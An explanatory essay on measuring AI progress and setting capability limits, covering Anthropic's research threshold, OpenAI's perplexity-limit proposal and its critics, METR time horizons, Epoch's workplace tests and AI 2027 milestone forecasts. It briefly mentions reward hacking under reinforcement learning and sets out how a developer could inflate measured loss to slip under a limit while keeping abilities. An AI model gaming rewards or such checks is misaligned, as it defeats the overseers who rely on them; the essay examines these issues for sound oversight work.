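As it had in May 2025, Anthropic did some of the extra work anyway. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it could show that the model had crossed the threshold.

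The April 2026 version of the policy gives two ways of reaching the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Two normal years are then worth 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one. Making every researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because research also needs computing power,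 and twice the input need not produce twice the progress. Anthropic rewrote this passage after readers pointed out that the previous version could refer to either kind of doubling.

The definition gives a precise size for the change, but nobody can observe how fast progress would have been in 2026 without AI assistance. If progress doubles just as the company hires more people and buys more chips, someone has to judge how much of the gain came from AI. The policy requires only that a large contribution from AI be plausible, so it again errs on the side of caution.

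Anthropic began mentioning the threshold in filings for its stock market listing in November 2026. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in a filing at the start of that month, the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed that it had previously noticed an acceleration of this kind only after it had happened.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Yet the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its testing and was dated November 9, stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

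As Zinner points out, both statements can be true. The April policy counted a doubling that Anthropic "observes or expects", so the company could reach the threshold before any particular model did. In mid-November, the answer to whether Anthropic had reached it could therefore depend on whether the question was about the company or its newest model.

Under the 2023 policy, a company without adequate protections for the next level would have had to pause. Reaching a threshold now triggers much less automatically. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of the policy that separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the research threshold, it plans to log and analyze all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects, test its models' behavior systematically and let an outside expert review its risk reports. It recommends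 a stronger standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue convincingly that no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone, because the least careful developers would set the pace if the careful ones stopped. But it commits to delaying its own work if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition is hard to satisfy when several companies have similarly capable models, so the commitment may never apply.

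The levels now have a smaller role. Anthropic still uses ASLs to refer to the protections on its existing models. For future models, it found fixed lists of controls too rigid and instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a summary of the rewritten policy, quotes the company as finding its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. An argument can take account of details that a list would miss, but people can disagree about whether it is strong, and Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide. A numerical threshold seems to avoid that disagreement.

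### What loss and perplexity measure

OpenAI proposed such a number in late November 2026. It comes from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. In this stage, the model learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

To measure how well a model predicts, testers give it text it hasn't trained on and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where ln is the natural logarithm:

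loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that was certain of every token and always right would have a loss of 0. Perplexity is the same information in another form:

perplexity = e^loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". To add some numbers, suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.2 after "I", "like" 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.1 after "I really like".

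| Token | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| like | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| **Average (the loss)** | | **1.54** |

The perplexity is e^1.54, or about 4.6. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.4, the loss would fall to 1.07 and the perplexity to 2.9.

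### OpenAI's figures

Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who had called for extreme caution in September, argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He says that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, the best way to track AI progress is to track how well models predict text.

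He also calls the model a "compressor", because good prediction and good compression are mathematically equivalent. If a program can predict most of a file, it needs to store only the corrections. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 to about 1.10, so the model with the lower loss could in principle compress the same text into 23% less space.

OpenAI has tracked this measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used internal code that it keeps out of training as the test text. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the results helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

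The loss figures in the table appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from them, and the last one gives the geometric mean of the probabilities for the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
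| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, made mistakes in school arithmetic. The average probability rose by only ten percentage points between it and a model that resolves open problems in mathematics. No one could have predicted such a large difference in ability from the numbers alone. People had to observe what the models could do at each loss and record it next to the figure, so the scale depends on the kind of capability description it seems to replace.

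In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR analyzed the 13 models for which OpenAI had published results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Newer models also train on more code, so they might have become better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested models with downloadable weights on web pages, code and a mixture of other texts. He found little sign of this problem, since the three sets of results correlated strongly. That makes the acceleration more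 believable, though OpenAI's own models might behave differently.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached "a certain concrete milestone". He acknowledges four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

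- Labs' figures are hard to compare.
- The measure is detached from evaluations that people can act on.
- It misses progress made after pretraining.
- It has an unknown floor. Some text is unpredictable however clever the reader is, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go.

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in their own post. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes the post's two principles. The limits on how far AI may surpass people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", but they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab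 that didn't.

### The same loss, different abilities

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's data and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

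The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report, gives Kaplan's figures comparing loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
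| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-4.5 is worse for the proposal. GPT-4.5 is better at predicting text, yet o3 is 12 points more capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Loss accurately measures prediction, but it puts these two models in the wrong order of ability, and a capability level should at least get that order right.

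Anthropic adapted the index from one that the research group Epoch AI had built to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A success on a hard test therefore counts for more, and a model can be scored even if it has taken only some of the tests. Another choice of benchmarks would give somewhat different scores, but few people who had used both o1 and GPT-4o would doubt that o1 could solve harder problems.

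OpenAI's curve shows the same problem over a longer period. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress between the two models by training models to reason. Someone watching only the loss in 2025 could have thought that AI had nearly stopped improving.

Kaplan also confirms that figures from different labs can't be compared, because each lab tests on its own code. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, which would make it easier to predict. According to oaoage, the slopes of the curves are comparable, but not their heights.

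Using the same text for everyone would not completely solve this, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Another model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole word is still 0.25, but the average loss per token is only 0.69, so the second model looks twice as good even though both predicted the word equally well. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. A common limit would require everyone to use the same correction.

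### What a limit on loss would do

Kaplan also worries that if developers agree to limit only pretraining, they'll put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief doesn't give his full reasons, but one danger is that a model that learns by earning rewards can learn to get a high score in ways its developers didn't intend.

Ivanov has estimated how much progress could continue under a limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so

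6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%.

On these figures, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of 35% to 75% for the share of the current speed that would remain, and Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. These companies would also respond to the limit by spending more on other ways to improve their models, so progress at a fixed loss might become faster than it was when nobody had a reason to aim for it.

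Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, add that developers could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to every token with a Z in it, so its perplexity is infinite. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones could work. If a lab made a model with a loss of 0.76 give a probability of one in a million to one token in every hundred, the measured loss would rise to about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's, while the model kept almost all its abilities. Inspectors would have to examine the training methods and data to catch this. It may sometimes be unclear whether a lab is cheating, for example when it starts training for something other than predicting the next token.

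They also expect an overhang, a stock of improvements that labs discover but can't yet use. If researchers found two years' worth of better training methods while a limit was in force, a company that broke the limit, or waited for it to loosen, could apply them all at once. Anyone who stole the methods could use them without waiting.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They think such a party could fairly easily build a shared test, labs that cheated badly would get caught, and an incomplete limit is better than none. They also think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a good safety argument, which is roughly what Anthropic's policy now relies on. This seems right, within limits, because two honest inspectors using the same model, text and method would get the same loss but might never agree about an argument.

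According to oaoage, Kaplan would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than text prediction is, but the last one again requires comparing actual progress with progress in a hypothetical year without AI's help. The Rupture Brief reports that he also wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs.

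### Where to put the limit

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in December that "we must establish a stopping point". His own landmarks suggest two candidates: 0.76, where the new mathematics began, and 0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the rate of improvement since February 2026, but would need nearly three years at the earlier rate. The choice between them might therefore determine whether a limit stopped a company almost at once or allowed it another generation of models.

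OpenAI's chart shows the loss at which abilities appeared in past models, but Pachocki's window from 0.68 to 0.70 is a guess about where more will appear. thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If Pachocki is wrong by a few hundredths, developers could pass the dangerous point before reaching the limit, even if every lab measured its loss perfectly.

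Altman and Brockman want the condition for moving past the limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Someone also has to decide how much bad behavior the monitors must catch, in which tests, and how they would know what they missed.

Larsen and colleagues would start now, at roughly the present loss, because they think alignment, security and society are already unprepared for what comes next. A developer who trusts today's monitoring would choose a lower loss, which models would reach later. Both could accept the same measurements and still choose different thresholds, because they disagree about how dangerous existing models are.

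## METR's time horizon and the step from a measurement to a level

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress in the working time of a skilled person, which most people understand more easily than a loss of 0.76. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. By November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

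METR's chart of these horizons has become famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart many people's "first introduction" to the idea that AI will be a big deal. Because horizons are expressed in familiar units of time, they are also easy to misread as levels. A one-month horizon doesn't mean that an AI can be left to work alone for a month, as an employee might be.

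### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) bases the measure on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a program for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

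METR hired professionals with about five years' experience and timed them on most of the tasks. It took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no human time.

AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools, then tried each task about eight times. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it set the pass mark at the level of human performance.

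The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β describes how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The values of h and β are those that best match the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

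To see how the curve behaves, take an invented model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86.

| Time a person needs | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so a fivefold increase has the same effect whether it is from 12 minutes to an hour or from one hour to five.

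The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably complete some tasks of a given length and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is measured in the time people need for a task, not the time an agent spends on it, and agents usually finish several times faster. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work.

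The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Between the two models, horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. In the updated paper, Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

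METR's researchers were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. If they had happened to choose unusually hard tasks, they would have underestimated every model's horizon, but the rate of growth would have changed little. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that it doesn't matter to the result whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds.

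### 27 hours, and the trouble with measuring more

The 27-hour figure comes from METR's November 20 update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025, they would have reached only about seven hours by November 2026.

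METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. Its January 2026 update had expanded the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more. When a model can do nearly everything in a test, its estimated horizon depends on a few long tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

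The problem grew with the next model, Opus 4.6. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, METR's Ajeya Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions reports that correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

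Longer tasks make longer horizons measurable, but the 27-hour estimate is still imprecise. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which would give a range of about 14 to 54 hours here.

Extending the test again will be expensive. If three people each attempted a task that takes a working year, METR would have to pay for about 6,000 hours of work to time that one task. It also isn't clear what such a task would look like, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last for months involve other people. One question in the January note is whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. The question has no right answer, because METR has no tasks that involve talking with a person over several turns.

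A harder problem is that much of AI research has no answer key. METR therefore asked models to grade philosophical arguments and to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. The models graded the arguments worse than people did, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, evaluation design improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" with newer models such as Opus 5.5.

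Those two phrases are levels on an ordinal scale, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR's figures are therefore most exact for the work that is easiest to check.

### How far is it to a work-month?

Turning a time horizon into a capability level requires a threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would be better than people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn to do a job.

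Ngo's description is much more demanding than METR's test. Ngo describes an AI that beats most experts across many kinds of work, whereas a one-month horizon means completing half of a set of month-long software tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the difference in a footnote, though they think a system that reached their threshold might be quite generally capable.

Someone else might prefer a work-year of 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed to reach a threshold T from 27 hours is

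log₂(T ÷ 27).

| Threshold | Doublings needed | If horizons double every 3.6 months | If they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, the four answers range from late summer 2027 to summer 2030. This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and it assumes that the 27-hour figure is right, that the rate stays constant, and that a horizon means the same thing for a year-long project as for a three-day one.

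The earliest and latest dates are 34 months apart. Raising the threshold from a month of work to a year delays the date by 13 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one. Switching from the fast rate to the slow one delays it by 9 months for a work-month and 21 for a work-year. If each pair is averaged, the threshold accounts for 19 of the 34 months and the rate for 15.

The starting point also affects the projected dates, though less. If the true horizon were half of METR's figure, every projected date would be one doubling time later, which is 3.6 or 7 months.

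It is also uncertain whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

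The leading models had passed that easy stretch by March 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then. But it shows that the conversion from human time to difficulty can change as tasks get longer, and nobody has measured that conversion for tasks that take months. *AI 2027* nevertheless uses the trend to help date a series of milestones.

### What the critics would change

The most common complaint is that METR mostly tests software work. In response, METR applied its method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found similar exponential growth across these fields but very different horizons. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting the screen. The January note puts Claude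 Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Time isn't always a good guide to difficulty, even within software. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a freelance programming job and a model's chance of completing it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. The January note's author says he still doesn't know why. Toby Ord raises the same doubt in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), pointing to simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AIs don't. But he also thinks such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests that METR is measuring something real.

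Other critics object that METR's standard tasks can be scored automatically. Developers train models on exactly that kind of problem, so the tests probably overstate the models' abilities. To investigate this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rates on messy and clean tasks rose at similar speeds. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when an automatic check scores it.

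A 50% success rate is too low for anyone who can't easily check the result. In the 2025 data, the horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter than those for 50%, but they doubled almost exactly as fast, every 204 days. Some work needs a success rate of at least 98%. On the invented curve from earlier, the 98% horizon is about 90 times shorter than the 50% one, so 27 hours would become about 18 minutes. That is only an illustration, because METR's data can't show the true shape of the curve at such high success rates. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length.

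The human times are also open to question. METR's professionals were new to each task, as a freelancer or a new employee would be. In a small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio applied generally, an experienced insider could do a 27-hour task in 1.5 to 5.4 hours. METR accepts the point and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for someone with little or no context.

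The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the human task times affect METR's results. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

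In most of its replies, METR agrees with its critics that the horizon would be shorter under other conditions, but argues that it would grow at about the same rate. If so, accepting an objection delays the projected date by a fixed amount, because a horizon k times shorter needs log₂ k more doublings.

| Change in what counts | Horizon is shorter by a factor of | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
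|---|---|---|
| 80% success instead of 50% | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 months |
| Insiders' working time instead of contractors' | 5 to 18 | 8 to 15 months |
| Visual computer use instead of software | 40 to 100 | 19 to 24 months |

At this speed, even a hundredfold difference adds a delay of only two years, so people who trust the trend worry less about such objections than the size of the factors might suggest. The ratios are based on models from 2025 or earlier and may have changed. The table would also badly understate the delays if the gap between tests and ordinary work were growing.

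Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart overstates how well models do on real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their models' performance on work inside the companies. He calculates that extrapolating METR's chart to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

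Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, which Naam built from Epoch's capabilities index. METR's own 27-hour horizon is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it would be 5.4 hours, or 27 times OpenAI's figure instead of 133. The difference is still large, and OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

It's harder to say whether the gap is widening. Five months is a short period, and staff who see a model improve may start giving it harder work, which would hold its success rate down. Some of their requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth were impossible, no model could reach 80%. His data are a good reason to doubt that a 27-hour horizon means 27 hours of an employee's work, but they are weaker evidence about the speed of progress.

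### An employer's standard

In October 2026 Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tested six models on 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch evaluated them by the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

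Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although they score about the same on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

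These results came out within days of METR's 27 hours, and the two are compatible. METR counts a task as done when the output passes a check, and its horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time. Epoch asks whether it could use the work as it is. Suppose an article has to meet ten requirements, and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. On average it meets nine, but it meets all ten only 35% of the time, so an editor would usually have to fix something.

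The models also lack an employee's knowledge of the organization, which METR deliberately leaves out of its human times. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. That result fits METR's comparison with contractors better than it fits the idea of an AI colleague.

Epoch's test covers only a few kinds of work at one research group, and people graded the results by judgment, so another employer might have been easier to satisfy. A model can also save its users a lot of time without meeting the standard, if correcting its draft is quicker than writing one. Fable 5.2 scored well above the October leaders only weeks after them, but it still didn't meet the employee standard on any task.

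## AI 2027 and its forecasts for a chain of milestones

If AI can help improve AI, reaching one capability level may speed up progress to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which this happens very quickly. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligent AI by December. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland wrote the scenario with three others. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published forecasts to support the dates and has repeatedly revised the forecasts since.

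### Four milestones

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the levels and estimates how long people would need to get from each one to the next without AI's help. It also estimates how much each level would speed up research on AI software.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Human research time to the next level | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
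| Superhuman coder | The coding of the best engineer | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| ASI | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | December 2027 | Not applicable | 2,000 times |

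With 5% of its computing budget, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has human researchers, and each must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research work, including choosing experiments and interpreting results.

The superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best is above the company's median one. These gaps are measured as ratios, so if the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, this AI's work would be worth 4 × 4 = 16 times the best researcher's. ASI requires a similar lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

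These definitions are much easier to check than a label like "Innovators", at least for the first two levels. The upper two are harder to check because no human has that level of ability to compare an AI against.

### Dating the superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods to date the first milestone, the superhuman coder. One was to extend METR's trend in time horizons. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and assumed that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

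Both also gave at least a 40% probability to a steeper curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. One reason was that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. The dates below are based only on these inputs.

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
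| Ten working years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| A month and a half | December 2028 | August 2027 |

The full simulation also allowed for AI speeding up research along the way, and both forecasters' medians came out in 2027.

Lifland and Jurkovic's other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. They expected AI to match the best people on it in about 2026, and listed what such an AI would still lack. They estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress, as did forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

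| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

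The sums are rough because each estimate has a long tail of higher values. The simulation then shortened the total to account for AI's help with research.

The largest disagreement is about work without clear feedback. Lifland guessed that an AI able to handle long, difficult projects would generalize to vaguer ones fairly easily. FutureSearch was more worried, noting that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. METR's later trouble with tasks that have no answer key suggests that this worry was justified.

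A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects to the forecast's method because people tend to discover new gaps after AI has crossed the ones they listed. An author of the forecast replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding, but accepted the warning. The forecast's row for "anything else" is meant to cover unlisted gaps, though there is little evidence for setting it at either 3 months or 15 months.

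After allowing for factors outside the models, Jurkovic gave a median of 2028, Lifland 2030 and FutureSearch 2033. All three are later than the scenario's date of 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues had used because it was their single most likely year for AGI. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year. In Lifland's revised gap model of May 2025, for instance, 2027 and 2028 were roughly tied as the most likely year, but the median was March 2030.

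### How 19 years become four months

For each step between the later milestones, such as the one from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would take with a fixed supply of chips, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI.

They assumed that about ten years of research at the 2025 pace would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce one as good as the best. Going from 10 years to 15 multiplies the total effort by 1.5. The next step is twice as large by definition, so it requires multiplying by 1.5 twice:

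15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 = 18.75, or about 19 years.

The speed-up is 25 at the start of this period and 250 at the end. Dividing 19 years by 25 gives nine months, and dividing it by 250 gives four weeks. If the speed-up grows exponentially as the work proceeds, the answer lies in between:

19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 0.3 years.

This agrees with the simulation's median of just under four months. But if the step from the median researcher to the best took ten years instead of five, the 19 years would grow to 60 and the four months to eleven. The simulation's 80% interval runs from about two weeks to 56 years.

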